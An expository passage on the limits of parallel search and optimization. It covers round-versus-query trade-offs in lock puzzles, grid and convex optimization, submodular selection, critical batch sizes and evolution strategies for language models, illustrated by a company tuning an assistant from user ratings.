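| 4 | ε^(2/R) × k, with R = 4 | 100,000 |
| About log2(1/ε), here 8 | k | 1,000,000 |

With one exchange, each learner searches a small random subset of the options. If there are 10,000 options, each of the million learners gets 60. It spends half of its trials looking for the best of its 60 and the other half measuring that one more precisely, then reports the result. At least 2,000 learners can be expected to pick the best option overall. The group then considers only the options that more than 1,000 learners picked, and chooses the one with the highest average payoff.

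The speed-up from k learners can't generally exceed √k because a learner that finds a good option can't get the others to help measure it. Suppose each of a million learners makes a thousandth as many trials as a lone learner would. Each is then a thousandth as likely to find the best option and, if it does, has a thousandth as many trials to test it with. Together, the million learners test the best option only about as many times as the lone learner would.

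The √k speed-up also assumes that each learner adapts on its own before the exchange, choosing later trials based on its earlier results. If a lone learner needed 10 million sequential trials, each of the million learners would still need about 10,000. With weekly feedback, that would take about 192 years.

The method with several exchanges is much better suited to slow feedback. Between exchanges, every learner tests all the remaining options equally often, without adapting, so these trials can run at the same time. After each exchange, the group drops the options that have fallen too far behind. With eight exchanges, the search takes eight rounds, or eight weeks.

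### Selecting and grouping items

Some problems have too many possible solutions to test each one, but a few rounds of testing can still find a good one. Suppose the company wants to choose 1,000 help articles out of a million so that its assistant can answer as many users' questions as possible. An article adds less if the articles already chosen cover similar questions. Mathematicians call a score with such diminishing returns submodular.

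The standard greedy method tests each remaining article alongside those already chosen, adds the one that helps most, and repeats. This takes 1,000 rounds and guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible score if adding an article never lowers the score. Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2018), in *An Exponential Speedup in Parallel Running Time for Submodular Maximization without Loss*, found a method that comes as close as desired to this guarantee in a number of rounds proportional to log n, where n is the number of items to choose from. Getting above 63% of the best possible score can take many more rounds.

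Balkanski and colleagues' method adds items in blocks. It measures how much each item adds, on average, to a random block, and drops the items that add little. Once a random block of the remaining items contributes close to its share of the missing value, the method adds that block and repeats. But the analysis of the basic version uses at least 20/ε blocks, where ε measures the shortfall allowed. With ε at 0.1, that is 200 blocks, so the company would have to choose well over 200 articles before the method could save any rounds. The number of rounds can't fall much further, because no method with substantially fewer than log n rounds can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best score.

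Grouping items can take even fewer rounds. Suppose the company has a million user complaints with up to 1,000 different causes, and people can judge whether two complaints have the same cause. In a single round it may have to compare every pair, which takes 500 billion comparisons. A fully serial search needs on the order of nk comparisons for n items and k groups, or about a billion here. Black, Mazumdar and Saha (2025), in *Learning Partitions with Optimal Query and Round Complexities*, proved that r rounds take on the order of

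n^(1 + 1/(2^r − 1)) × k^(1 − 1/(2^r − 1))

comparisons. This is about 10 billion for two rounds, 2.7 billion for three and 1.25 billion for five. The best earlier method that used only on the order of nk comparisons took k − 1 rounds, or 999 in this example. In general, about log log n rounds are enough.

A simple scheme shows how two rounds can save so many comparisons. The company first divides the complaints into 100 batches of 10,000 and compares every pair within each batch, which takes 5 billion comparisons. Each batch then has at most 1,000 groups, and the company picks one complaint to represent each group. In the second round, it compares all the representatives with one another. There are up to 100,000 of them, so this takes up to another 5 billion comparisons. If two representatives match, so do all the complaints in their groups, and the company doesn't have to compare those individually.

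As with the lock, a single round needs fewer questions when each answer is more informative. If a person could look at 1,000 complaints and say how many different causes they have, Black and colleagues' results imply that about a million such questions, ignoring logarithmic factors, would be enough in one round.

### Known options and simple effects

A few rounds are enough in all these cases because the searcher knows the options beforehand or knows that their effects combine in a simple way. With 1,000 known variants, it can list every test before it starts. It can't test all 2^50 combinations of 50 settings, but if the effects add up, it can predict the result of every combination from 50 measurements. Similarly, comparing one representative from each of two groups of complaints is enough to determine how the whole groups are related.

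Working out the answer from the measurements can still be hard. Doerr's example is finding the largest group of people in a network who are all directly connected to one another. For 1,000 people, one round of 499,500 questions, one for each pair, reveals the whole network. Finding the group may then take an extremely long time to compute, but it requires no further trials except to confirm the answer.

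One round can also be enough when effects are somewhat more complicated. With a million users on random combinations of 50 settings, the company can estimate how far the joint effect of each of the 1,225 pairs differs from the sum of its separate effects, with a typical error of 0.2 points. Each further setting in an interaction doubles this error, because fewer users have any particular combination. The error is 0.4 points for interactions among three settings and 51 points for those among ten. If the product didn't improve at all until all 50 settings were right, each trial would show only whether the whole combination was right. Even with exact feedback, finding that combination at a million trials a week would take about 11 million years on average.

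## Which searches need many rounds however many trials run at once?

Running more trials at once helps least when one step has to succeed before the next can affect the score. The simplest example is a first-error lock, which displays the number of correct digits before the first error. Suppose a lock with 300 binary digits displays 4 after a trial. The first four digits are right and the fifth is wrong, so the searcher knows the first five digits of the hidden string. The other 295 digits had no effect on the display, so the trial gives no information about them.

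### A lock that stops at the first error

With one trial per round, the searcher keeps the digits it knows and guesses the rest at random. Each trial reveals the first wrong digit and, on average, one correctly guessed digit before it. That makes about two new digits per trial, so opening the lock takes about 150 rounds.

With 1,024 trials per round, the searcher can enter every combination of the next ten digits. One of them must be right, so each round reveals at least ten digits. In general, N trials reveal about log2 N digits per round. A 300-digit lock takes about 30 rounds with a thousand trials each, or 10 rounds with a billion. Running a million times as many trials per round therefore cuts the number of rounds to a third. If each round takes a week, the search shortens from seven months to ten weeks.

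Choosing the strings more cleverly can't improve on this by much. Every combination of the undiscovered digits is equally likely, so the chance that at least one of N strings matches the next log2 N + j of them is at most 2^(−j). A round therefore reveals at most log2 N + 2 digits on average. Finishing in a single round would take about 10^90 trials. If the lock displayed the total number of correct digits instead, 128 trials in a single round would be enough.

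A company could face this problem if its assistant books travel in ten steps and users leave at the first mistake. When the assistant fails at step three, the company learns nothing about its instructions for steps four to ten. But it may be able to start some users at step four, with the earlier steps already filled in correctly. It can then test all the steps in the same week.

### Search by random mutation

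The searcher above knows that the digits count from left to right. Evolutionary algorithms often lack such information about which part of a candidate to change next, so they need many more trials. Lehre and Sudholt analysed methods that make each new candidate by randomly changing a single earlier one, and that treat all positions and both digit values alike. On the first-error lock, a change helps only if it flips the first wrong digit and leaves the correct digits before it unchanged. For a string of n digits, the chance of this is at most on the order of 1/n for most of the search.

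Running more trials per round therefore gives a proportional speed-up only up to about n trials. With 300 digits, such a method needs on the order of 90,000 rounds with one trial each, or 300 rounds with 300 trials each. Beyond that point, most rounds already contain a useful change, and extra trials help only by making longer lucky runs more likely. Even with a billion trials per round, the method would still need at least about 20 rounds, up to a constant factor. Lehre and Sudholt's best method takes on the order of 300 rounds, and they left open whether that gap can be closed.

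They also proved a limit for every problem with a single best string. With λ trials per round, a mutation method will almost certainly fail to find that string in fewer than

n ÷ (60 ln λ)

rounds. For 300 digits and a million trials per round this is less than one, so the formula is no use for small problems. It does describe how slowly breadth helps in large ones: increasing λ from a thousand to a billion lowers the limit by only a factor of three. A similar limit applies to reaching any one of a very large set of targets, such as all the local optima of a problem that has many.

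The limit also holds for the lock that displays the total number of correct digits. A searcher who pools all the results can solve that lock in one round, so the need for many rounds comes from the search method rather than the lock. Near the best string, the chance that a mutated copy beats the current best by z digits falls at least as fast as 2^(−z/2), so the best of λ copies gains only on the order of ln λ digits.

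All of this concerns only mutation, not pooled learning or recombination (building a candidate from parts of two or more earlier ones).

### Preparing for every possible result

A searcher can always remove rounds by running every possible later trial in advance. If each trial has a yes-or-no result, there are two possible second trials, four possible third trials, and so on. Running all of them at once replaces q serial trials with 2^q − 1 parallel ones (Canonne and Gur, 2018, *An Adaptivity Hierarchy Theorem for Property Testing*). Ten serial trials become 1,023, and twenty become about a million.

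A round of a million exact trials can therefore always replace about twenty serial yes-or-no trials, provided the searcher can write down every possible follow-up beforehand. Whether it can replace more than that depends on the problem.

In pointer chasing, a searcher with more rounds can do much better. Suppose there are ten tables of 1,000 numbered entries, and each entry in the first nine tables gives the number of an entry in the next. The searcher starts at a given entry in the first table, follows the numbers to the last table, and checks whether the entry it reaches there contains a zero. With ten rounds, it needs to read only ten entries, but with fewer, it has to read some entries before it knows whether they are on the path.

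Huseynzade (2025), in *An Exact Rounds-versus-Queries Trade-off for Pointer Chasing, Machine-Checked in Lean 4*, worked out the exact cost. With k tables of m entries and d rounds, where d is at most k, the searcher needs

(k − d)m + d

reads in the worst case. In the example, the costs are as follows.

| Rounds | Entries read |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 1,009 |
| 5 | 5,005 |
| 1 | 9,001 |

Each round removed adds 999 reads. The method is to follow the chain one entry at a time while rounds remain, then read all the remaining tables in full.

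Huseynzade proves that no search can do better by imagining an opponent who fills in the tables as the searcher reads them. The opponent gives almost every entry its own number, so entries off the chain reveal nothing about the chain. When the searcher reads the next entry on the chain, the opponent makes it lead to an unread entry in a later table. The searcher can get past a table only by reading the right entry, which happens at most once per round, or by reading the whole table.

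A company with a ten-stage product would be in a similar position if the best version of each stage depended on the version chosen for the stage before. If it can test any version of a stage after any version of the previous one, it could finish in one week instead of ten, using about 900 times as many tests. A company with a million users might well accept that increase. The first-error lock is much worse because the searcher can't test digit 200 until the first 199 are right.

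This only works if the tables are small. A table with one entry for every combination of 50 two-valued settings would have 2^50 entries, too many to read in practice.

Canonne and Gur had shown earlier that removing a single round can greatly increase the number of queries needed. They studied property testing, in which an algorithm reads a small part of an object and decides whether the object has some property or is far from having it. For every k up to nearly n, they built a property that takes roughly k queries to test in k + 1 rounds but on the order of n queries in k rounds.

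That property is artificial, but Canonne and Gur found a milder example in networks where each node has only a few links. With two rounds, the number of queries needed to tell a network without triangles from one with many doesn't depend on the network's size. With one round, it grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of nodes, which is about 32,000 for a billion nodes. Canonne and Gur also asked for general bounds on how many more queries are needed when rounds are removed, and Huseynzade's formula answers this only for pointer chasing.

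### Finding a low point on a grid

Some searches need only a few rounds if enough trials can run at once, but would need far fewer trials in total if they used many rounds. Suppose a company wants to reduce complaints about a product that has three settings, each with 1,000 possible values. It will accept any combination where moving one setting by one step would not reduce complaints further. Such a combination is a local minimum on a three-dimensional grid of a billion points.

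Brânzei and Li worked out how the number of trials depends on the number of rounds. For a grid with d dimensions and n points along each side, a search with k rounds needs on the order of

n^((d^(k+1) − d^k) ÷ (d^k − 1))

trials, where d is at least 2 and k is a small fixed number. They also bounded the cost when the number of rounds grows with the grid. For the company's billion points, up to constant factors and assuming exact scores, the results are as follows.

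| Rounds | Trials in total |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion |
| 2 | 5.6 million |
| 3 | 1.7 million |
| 4 | 1.2 million |
| about 32 | 100,000 to 316,000 |
| about 1,000 | 32,000 to 100,000 |
| no limit | 32,000 |

The ranges for three dimensions reflect a gap between what the paper proves necessary and what its best method needs. In five or more dimensions, its upper and lower bounds match.

The two-round method divides the grid into cubes about 178 points wide. In the first round, the company tests every point on the cubes' surfaces and finds the lowest. A downhill path from that point can't leave its cube, because it would have to pass through a lower surface point. So the cube must contain a local minimum, which the company finds in the second round by testing every point inside.

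Adding a second round cuts the number of trials by a factor of nearly 180, more than any other round does. A third cuts it by only about another factor of three, but going from three rounds to unlimited rounds still cuts it by a factor of more than 50.

With unlimited rounds, the searcher can test about 32,000 random points, start from the best, and walk downhill. Roughly 32,000 of the billion points will be lower than the starting point, so the walk takes at most about 32,000 steps, each of which depends on the one before. Brânzei and Li shorten the walk by running parts of it in parallel. While one process walks down from a point, another tests the surface of a cube around that point and starts the next walk from the lowest point on that surface.

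If each round takes a week, the search that uses the fewest trials could last about 600 years. A three-round search would take three weeks, and a company with a few million users could run enough trials for it. Many rounds are therefore necessary only when trials are scarce.

That solution stops working as the number of settings grows. With ten settings of ten values each, a single round takes ten billion trials. Adding any small, fixed number of rounds still leaves the total at about a billion, while a fully serial search needs about 100,000. These figures ignore constant factors, which can grow with the number of settings.

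### Bowls with many dimensions

When a search has hundreds of thousands of numerical settings, as in a machine-learning model, a searcher can't cover a grid of their possible values. The usual approach is to minimize the score by following its slope downhill. Suppose the score is convex, or bowl-shaped, but may have sharp creases where its slope changes abruptly. Convexity means the searcher can't get stuck in a false minimum.

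Balkanski and Singer gave an exact limit for this case. Let n be the number of settings, G the steepest possible slope, and D the greatest distance between two allowed points. The searcher may make any number of queries per round that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. For any method with r rounds, there is a function on which it can't reliably get the error below

GD × (1/(2√(r + 1)) − (r + ½) log n/√n)

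With a billion settings, for example, 15 rounds leave an error of at least 0.11GD. Ordinary methods that make one query per round also reduce the error in proportion to 1/√r, where r is the number of rounds, so halving the error takes about four times as many rounds with or without parallel queries. If the bowl also curves upwards by at least some minimum amount everywhere, the error can fall in proportion to 1/r, but parallel queries still don't improve that rate.

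The bound holds only up to about n^(1/3) rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, because the subtracted term eventually exceeds the first. With a million settings, it does so before round 15. Balkanski and Singer credit Nemirovski with a similar 1994 result for a different measure of distance.

Their hard function works much like the first-error lock. At each point, it equals the largest of r + 1 pieces, each with its own hidden direction. The pieces are offset so that a searcher sees only the first one it hasn't yet worked out. In a space with very many dimensions, almost every guess is nearly perpendicular to a given hidden direction, so even an enormous batch is unlikely to include one that exposes a later piece, and each round reveals only one piece.

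Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization*, extended the limit to about √n rounds, again ignoring logarithms. For points within distance 1 of the centre, they built a function on which the error after r rounds is almost certainly at least 1/(4√r). The function has the same kind of hidden pieces, plus a steep wall that conceals them from almost any query far from the centre. Queries close to the centre line up with the hidden directions even less.

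Running many trials at once does reduce the number of rounds when the error ε must be very small. Bubeck and colleagues found a method that takes about n^(1/3)/ε^(2/3) rounds if the slope is at most 1 and the lowest point is within a distance of 1 of the centre. They conjectured that this is the best possible for errors between 1/n and 1/√n. With a million settings and an error of 0.0001, the method takes about 46,000 rounds, compared with roughly 9 million for the best serial method. But it makes about 10^14 queries per round, ignoring logarithms. No company has enough users for that, and 46,000 weekly rounds would take almost 900 years.

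These limits hold whether a query returns a slope or only a score. If scores are exact, a searcher can calculate the slope at a point by testing small changes around it in the same round. The best known methods need more rounds when scores are noisy. Abronin, Gasnikov and Dvinskikh (2026), in *Gradient-Free Methods for Stochastic Convex Optimization with Stochastic Functional Constraints*, put the number at about n^(1/4)/ε, or 316,000 in the same example. It is not known whether fewer would be enough.

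Other work from 2026 extends the limits to new settings but does not resolve Bubeck and colleagues' conjecture. In *Bias-Reduced and Parallel Heavy-Tailed Stochastic Convex Optimization in $\ell_p$ Geometries*, Nie, Shyam and Bullins (2026) proved stronger limits for measures of distance that give more weight to the largest changes. For one such measure, the ℓ4 norm, running many trials at once gives no substantial help for about the first n^0.4 rounds.

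The number of dimensions makes a very large difference. *Randomized Parallel Complexity of Weakly Convex Optimization* (Liu, 2026) studies the search for a nearly flat point on functions that may have dips and bumps, but whose downward curvature is limited. In sufficiently high dimensions, the number of rounds needed grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is how far from flat the result may be, even with polynomially many queries per round. A tenfold improvement therefore takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

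When a search tunes a single setting, running P queries per round divides the number of rounds by about log2(P + 1). A searcher can test 1,000 points along an interval, identify which of the 1,001 gaps contains the answer, and repeat within that gap. Narrowing an interval to a billionth of its width takes 30 rounds with one query each, or three rounds with 1,000 each. The first-error lock follows the same logarithmic rule, but finding its 300 digits is like finding a number to 300 binary places. Few real settings need that much precision, so tuning one setting rarely takes many rounds.

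Smooth functions with noisy slopes behave differently, because breadth can average out the noise.

### The last few per cent of a selection problem

In the help-article example, the company could get close to 63% of the best possible score in a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of articles. Li, Liu and Vondrák (2020), in *A Polynomial Lower Bound on Adaptive Complexity of Submodular Maximization*, proved that getting closer to that figure requires many more rounds. With n items and r rounds, where r is less than a small power of n, no method can guarantee more than

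1 − 1/e − c × min(1/r, (log n)²/r³)

of the best score, where c is a positive constant. To come within ε of 63%, a searcher therefore needs at least on the order of 1/ε rounds. Once ε falls below about 1/log n, the required number grows more slowly, as (log n)^(2/3)/ε^(1/3).

Li and colleagues hide the good items behind a series of layers. Until the searcher identifies one layer, its queries can't distinguish that layer from the next. Each round can therefore uncover only one layer, and a searcher who stops early has to choose from worse items.

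The best methods cited take on the order of (log n)/ε² rounds, far more than the lower bound. For a million articles and an ε of 0.05, ignoring constants, the lower bound is about 20 rounds, while the methods are guaranteed to finish only within about 8,000. The company would do better to add its 1,000 articles one at a time, which takes 1,000 rounds.

A related problem shows no such growth in its hardest cases. In this problem, the company may choose any number of articles, and adding one can lower the score. The best possible guarantee is half the maximum score. Li and colleagues proved that if a random selection falls short of half by a margin δ, a method using on the order of 1/δ² rounds beats half. The problems that seem to need the most rounds are therefore those where a random selection, which takes one round, already gets almost half the maximum score.

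### When the calculation itself is serial

All these limits come from information that the searcher has to get by trying things. The Serial Scaling Hypothesis, which Liu and colleagues illustrated with Sudoku puzzles, concerns a different limit, since a computer may have all the information it needs and still have to do a long chain of calculations that each depend on earlier ones. The hypothesis is that many important machine-learning problems are like this, including reasoning, decision-making and predicting physical systems, so more parallel computing alone isn't enough.

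Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if a network of simple logic gates can solve it with a width that grows no faster than a power of the input size and a depth that grows much more slowly, at most as a power of the input size's logarithm. They call every other problem inherently serial.

One example is Rule 110, in which a row of black and white cells changes step by step according to eight fixed rules. No known general method computes the millionth row without working through most of the rows before it.

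The lack of a known shortcut doesn't prove that none exists. Liu and colleagues assume that some problems a computer can solve in polynomial time are inherently serial. Most complexity theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it. The limits for locks, grids and convex functions don't depend on any such assumption, because they are limits on queries and hold even with unlimited calculation between rounds.

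The hypothesis matters for outcome-scored searches partly because a single trial can be serial. To measure an AI agent's performance over 100 dependent steps, a developer generally has to let it take those steps in order. Liu and colleagues point out that running many attempts at once gives a more precise average but doesn't shorten any one attempt. Similarly, if each user needs a week to judge an assistant, collecting judgments from a million users at once still takes a week.

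They also cite experiments in which depth beat width inside AI systems. In one, an eight-layer network controlled a simulated humanoid better than a four-layer network that was 16 times as wide. In another, long chains of reasoning scored higher on mathematics benchmarks than a majority vote among shorter chains with the same total amount of text. But Bay and Yearick's results showed that voting is a weak way to use parallel attempts, and a search that can recognize a success would lose less by running attempts in parallel.

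### Worst cases and ordinary problems

Most of these limits concern the hardest version of a problem, which mathematicians often construct so that each step can be found only after the one before it. Liu and colleagues' caution that practical cases may be easier than the worst case applies here too. A product with a million settings has as many dimensions as the hard convex functions, but if each setting has a separate effect on the score, none has to be found before another, and one large enough round can find the best value of every setting.

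A company can't always tell from its first round which kind of problem it has. If it entered a million random strings into the first-error lock, digit 200 would appear to have no effect, just like an irrelevant setting. The company could test the same changes again around its new best candidate. If a setting that made no difference before now changes the score, the search contains steps that the first round couldn't reach. If the setting still makes no difference, it may be irrelevant, or an earlier error may still be masking its effect.

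## What changes when a system learns from every trial?

A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, far too many to test as separate options. Developers instead combine the results of a whole round of trials into one small change to all of those numbers, then repeat. Extra trials help much more in this kind of round than in one that only picks a winner, up to a limit that depends on the problem.

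The system adjusts its settings by following the gradient, a list of how much the score would rise if each setting increased slightly. Changing every setting in proportion to its entry in the list raises the score more than any other small change of the same overall size.

A company can estimate the gradient from scores alone. Suppose its assistant has 400 numerical settings, such as the typical length of an answer, and the company randomly raises or lowers every setting slightly for each user. For each setting, it compares the scores from users who had the higher value with those from users who had the lower one, just as it did with yes-or-no settings.

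If each small change raises or lowers approval by 0.05 percentage points, the two groups differ by 0.1 points. With a million yes-or-no ratings, the typical error in that difference is also 0.1 points, so the company finds the better direction for about 84% of the settings. Moving every setting in the direction that rated higher raises approval by about 13.7 points. Keeping the best version would gain only about 2.3 points from the same ratings, because approval varies between versions with a standard deviation of one point.

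The estimate only holds near the current settings. Longer answers may help only up to a point, and changing one setting can alter the effect of another. The company therefore has to change the settings by a limited amount and measure again, so the search still takes multiple rounds even when the system learns from every trial.

### Noise and curvature

Over many rounds, breadth gives almost no help with the sharply creased bowls of the previous section. It helps more when the bowl is smooth and the slopes are noisy. Woodworth, Bullins and colleagues (2021), in *The Min-Max Complexity of Distributed Stochastic Convex Optimization with Intermittent Communication*, worked out how much M parallel workers can achieve in R rounds if each makes K noisy gradient estimates per round. With the minibatch method, which averages a whole round's estimates into one step, and a form of gradient descent that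 also uses the direction of earlier steps, the remaining error is at most on the order of

HB²/R² + σB/√(MKR)

The error is how far the final result falls short of the best possible one. H is the greatest curvature, meaning the fastest the slope can change with distance. B is the greatest possible distance from the starting point to the best point, and σ is the typical error in one gradient estimate.

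Adding workers shrinks only the second term. If HB² = 1, σB = 100 and K = 1, the errors, ignoring constant factors, are as follows.

| Workers | Rounds | Curvature term | Noise term | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1 billion | 10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 10 million | 20 | 0.0025 | 0.007 | 0.0096 |

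At 10 million workers, the two terms are equal. Increasing the number of workers to a billion cuts the error to 0.011, while keeping 10 million and doubling the rounds cuts it to 0.0096 with one-fiftieth as many estimates. Even a perfectly accurate gradient describes the slope at only one point, and a long step may end where the slope is quite different.

Users give a live product scores rather than gradients. Estimating hundreds or billions of slopes from one score makes the noise σ very large. A live product therefore has more noise to average away than a system that can calculate its own gradient, so extra trials stay useful for longer.

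Woodworth and colleagues proved that local SGD, in which each worker takes K steps alone between exchanges, can't help much on smooth, bowl-shaped functions in general. No method beats the better of two simple ones by more than logarithmic factors. One is the minibatch method, and the other has a single worker take all K × R steps while the rest do nothing. In the ten-round example, the minibatch method is better until K reaches 10 million.

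The worst case resembles the first-error lock, because M workers can advance only about log M links along a hidden chain in each round. The proof requires an enormous number of settings, and Woodworth and colleagues acknowledge that other methods do better in practice on some specific problems.

Quadratic functions, whose curvature is the same everywhere, are an exception. For these, the error depends on K and R only through their product, so exchanging results once can be enough. This works because the average of the slopes at the workers' positions equals the slope at their average position. Even when the workers run separately, their average position therefore moves as a single worker would with far less noise. On other functions the two slopes differ, and averaging can't fully remove the resulting error.

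But each worker must take its K × R steps in sequence, so a search of 100 steps with weekly feedback still takes about two years.

If a quadratic has few settings, the company can avoid this sequence by estimating the whole surface in one round, just as it could estimate the pairwise effects of 50 settings. But a quadratic with a billion settings has about 5 × 10^17 unknown coefficients.

### The critical batch size

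In machine learning, a batch is the set of examples or trials that the developer averages into one step. The critical batch size is roughly the size beyond which larger batches stop saving many steps. McCandlish and colleagues proposed a formula for it in 2018, which Li, Wang and colleagues restate in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026):

steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch ÷ batch)

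For example, if the minimum is 1,000 steps and the critical batch is 10,000 trials, the formula gives the following.

| Batch | Steps | Total trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11,000 | 11 million |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 20 million |
| 100,000 | 1,100 | 110 million |
| 1 million | 1,010 | 1.01 billion |

At the critical batch, the search takes twice the minimum number of steps. A batch 100 times larger cuts the number of steps by less than half but uses 50 times as many trials. If each step takes a week, the search takes 19 years even with the largest batch in the table.

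McCandlish and colleagues estimated the critical batch size from the gradient noise scale, which is the variance of the gradient across examples divided by the squared length of the true gradient. At that batch size, the noise left after averaging is as large as the true gradient.

*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found the noise scale unreliable for language models. Its derivation assumes plain stochastic gradient descent and equal curvature in every direction, but developers usually train language models with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter separately.

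Merrill and colleagues measured the critical batch directly on OLMo, an open language model, in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They took copies saved at different stages of training. From each copy, they ran training several times with different batch sizes, each time for another 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). When they multiplied the batch by k, they multiplied the learning rate, which controls the length of each step, by √k. They defined the critical batch as the largest one whose loss, a measure of prediction error, ended no more than 0.01 above that of any smaller batch.

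In both models, the critical batch was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or about 17 million tokens. The noise scale gave values several orders of magnitude lower. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also finds that the number of steps needed to reach a given loss at a given batch size hardly depends on model size, though it does depend on the amount of training data.

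Merrill and colleagues then trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a batch that started at 1,024 documents and doubled after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. This took 43% fewer steps than keeping the batch at 1,024, and the final loss was slightly lower. A run that used 4,096 documents throughout took 75% fewer steps and ended with a loss of 2.551, compared with 2.549 for the small batch. Exceeding the critical batch early in training therefore raised the final loss very little, and a developer with a limited number of rounds might well accept the increase.

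Smaller batches may still make better use of each example. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-million-parameter model with batches from 1 to 4,096, tuning the training method for each size. The smallest batch gave the lowest loss for the same amount of data. They suggest that large batches are harder to train with because they use longer steps, so the training method has to predict the loss further from the current point. But the smallest batch took about 1.2 million steps and the largest only 286, and a search that waits a week for feedback after each step could not take 1.2 million.

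These language models learned from existing text. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives scores and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well, which is closer to an outcome-scored search. Li, Wang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a program checking eight answers to each. Between 64 and 1,024 problems per update, the model learned about equally well from the same total number of answers, so a batch 16 times as large needed about a sixteenth as many updates. This no longer held at 2,048 problems. The result also depended on raising the learning rate with the batch size. When they doubled the batch without raising the rate, the model needed 67% more answers.

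The critical batch also depends on how the developer trains. In *Two Clocks*, Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) took eight training steps on each batch of answers before generating new ones. As they raised the learning rate tenfold, the critical batch fell from about 9,000 answers to 2,000. Under the usual rule for adjusting the learning rate, larger batches mean fewer, longer steps, which lose more to curvature. A developer who lengthens the steps to save rounds therefore reaches the limit of useful parallelism at a smaller batch size. After the first of the eight steps, the model is also learning from answers generated by a slightly older version of itself, and delayed feedback widens that gap.

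*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar levelling off. The model's detection score was 0.18 with a batch size of 128, 0.81 with 1,024, and 0.85 with both 2,048 and 4,096.

A company with a million users has far more trials per round than these critical batches, but a million ratings might still be below the critical batch for learning from ratings. A user's rating is a much noisier signal than a program's check of a mathematics answer, and if the noise-scale formula is even roughly right, ten times as much noise raises the critical batch a hundredfold.

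### Learning from copies that are all worse

Evolution strategies estimate a gradient by changing the model itself. The developer makes many copies of the model, adds a small random change to every parameter of each copy, and scores the copies. The developer then adds a weighted average of these changes to the original, with positive weights for copies that scored above the group's average and negative weights for those that scored below it.

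*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) applies this to language models with billions of parameters and reports strong results. That was surprising because, according to an earlier theoretical analysis, the resources needed for such a search grow with the square of the number of parameters.

In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) studied how this can work with only 30 copies per step. In their main experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model learned small Sudoku puzzles or a number game over 500 steps. They scored every copy on the same 800 problems, for a total of 24,000 trials per step. For most of the training, all 30 copies did worse than the original, yet the average of their changes kept improving it.

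The copies do worse because the score curves downwards in many directions, so a large random change usually does harm. But with billions of parameters, all the random changes have almost exactly the same length and do roughly the same harm, so the differences between the copies' scores still show which changes point in better directions.

Averaging N copies leaves the useful part of the step the same size and shrinks the random part in proportion to 1/√N. With 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, the random part is still about 15,000 times as long as the useful one. The method works because language models can tolerate very large random changes of this kind.

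Dailey and colleagues also tried moving the original toward only the top-scoring copy, using a step of the usual length. It improved less than with averaging. On a slope without curvature, averaging 30 copies makes about 2.7 times as much progress as following the best one. With a million copies, averaging would make about 200 times as much, provided the model has many more than a million parameters.

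In tests on Sudoku, the gain per step levelled off at about 30 copies. By then, the random part of the step did little harm, and adding copies doesn't enlarge the useful part. These tests kept the learning rate fixed. In Dailey and colleagues' formula, the harm from randomness rises with the square of the learning rate and is inversely proportional to the number of copies, so a larger group could take longer steps. Curvature along the gradient would eventually limit the step length too.

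The random changes also have to be large enough for their effects to stand out from the noise. When Dailey and colleagues made them smaller, more of the copies beat the original but the model learned more slowly. A company using this method on live users might therefore have to give nearly all of them a product worse than its current one. At one step a week, 500 steps would also take almost ten years.

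Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, trained a small language model from scratch using up to 1,048,576 randomly changed copies per step. To reduce the computing resources needed per copy, they built each random change from two narrow matrices instead of one full-sized matrix, which lets a single processor score many copies at once. With the largest number of copies, the model's loss was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a model trained with ordinary gradients on the same number of text sequences per step. The evolution strategies run used about 180 times as much processor time. The two models also had different designs, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

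A group of two copies did much worse, and Sarkar and colleagues conclude that training from scratch needs large groups. An already trained model may need fewer copies because it tolerates random changes well. The gap between 30 copies and a million is also smaller than it looks, since each of Dailey and colleagues' 30 copies attempted 800 problems.

Sarkar and colleagues also compared their method with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, on a number game. On the same hardware and in the same time, their method generated 1,024 answers at once and made 618 updates, while GRPO generated 64 at once and made 915 updates. Their model reached 35% accuracy, compared with 23% for GRPO's. The wider search did better with about a third fewer updates, though the difference in method may account for some of the improvement.

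### When a better policy reaches new situations

Averaging more results doesn't help if the current system never reaches the situations that matter. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. When a task takes several steps, the situations a policy encounters depend on its earlier actions.

*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) reviews what a developer can learn from the records of an older policy. Finding the best actions is hard when the old policy rarely takes them, because the records then contain few examples of what happens afterwards. The weakest condition the paper describes for learning the best policy accurately is that, for at least one best policy, the records include every situation it would encounter and the actions it would take there.

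Suppose an assistant must make ten good choices in a row. If the old policy makes each good choice half the time, about 1,000 of a million user records will contain all ten. If it makes each one 10% of the time, the chance of all ten is one in ten billion, so a million records will almost certainly contain no such run. If it never makes one of the choices, no number of records will contain all ten.

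A second round can solve the 10% case. About ten of the million users will see the first five good choices. If the company can tell from those users' results that the choices were good, it can build them into the next policy. About ten users in the second round will then see all ten good choices.

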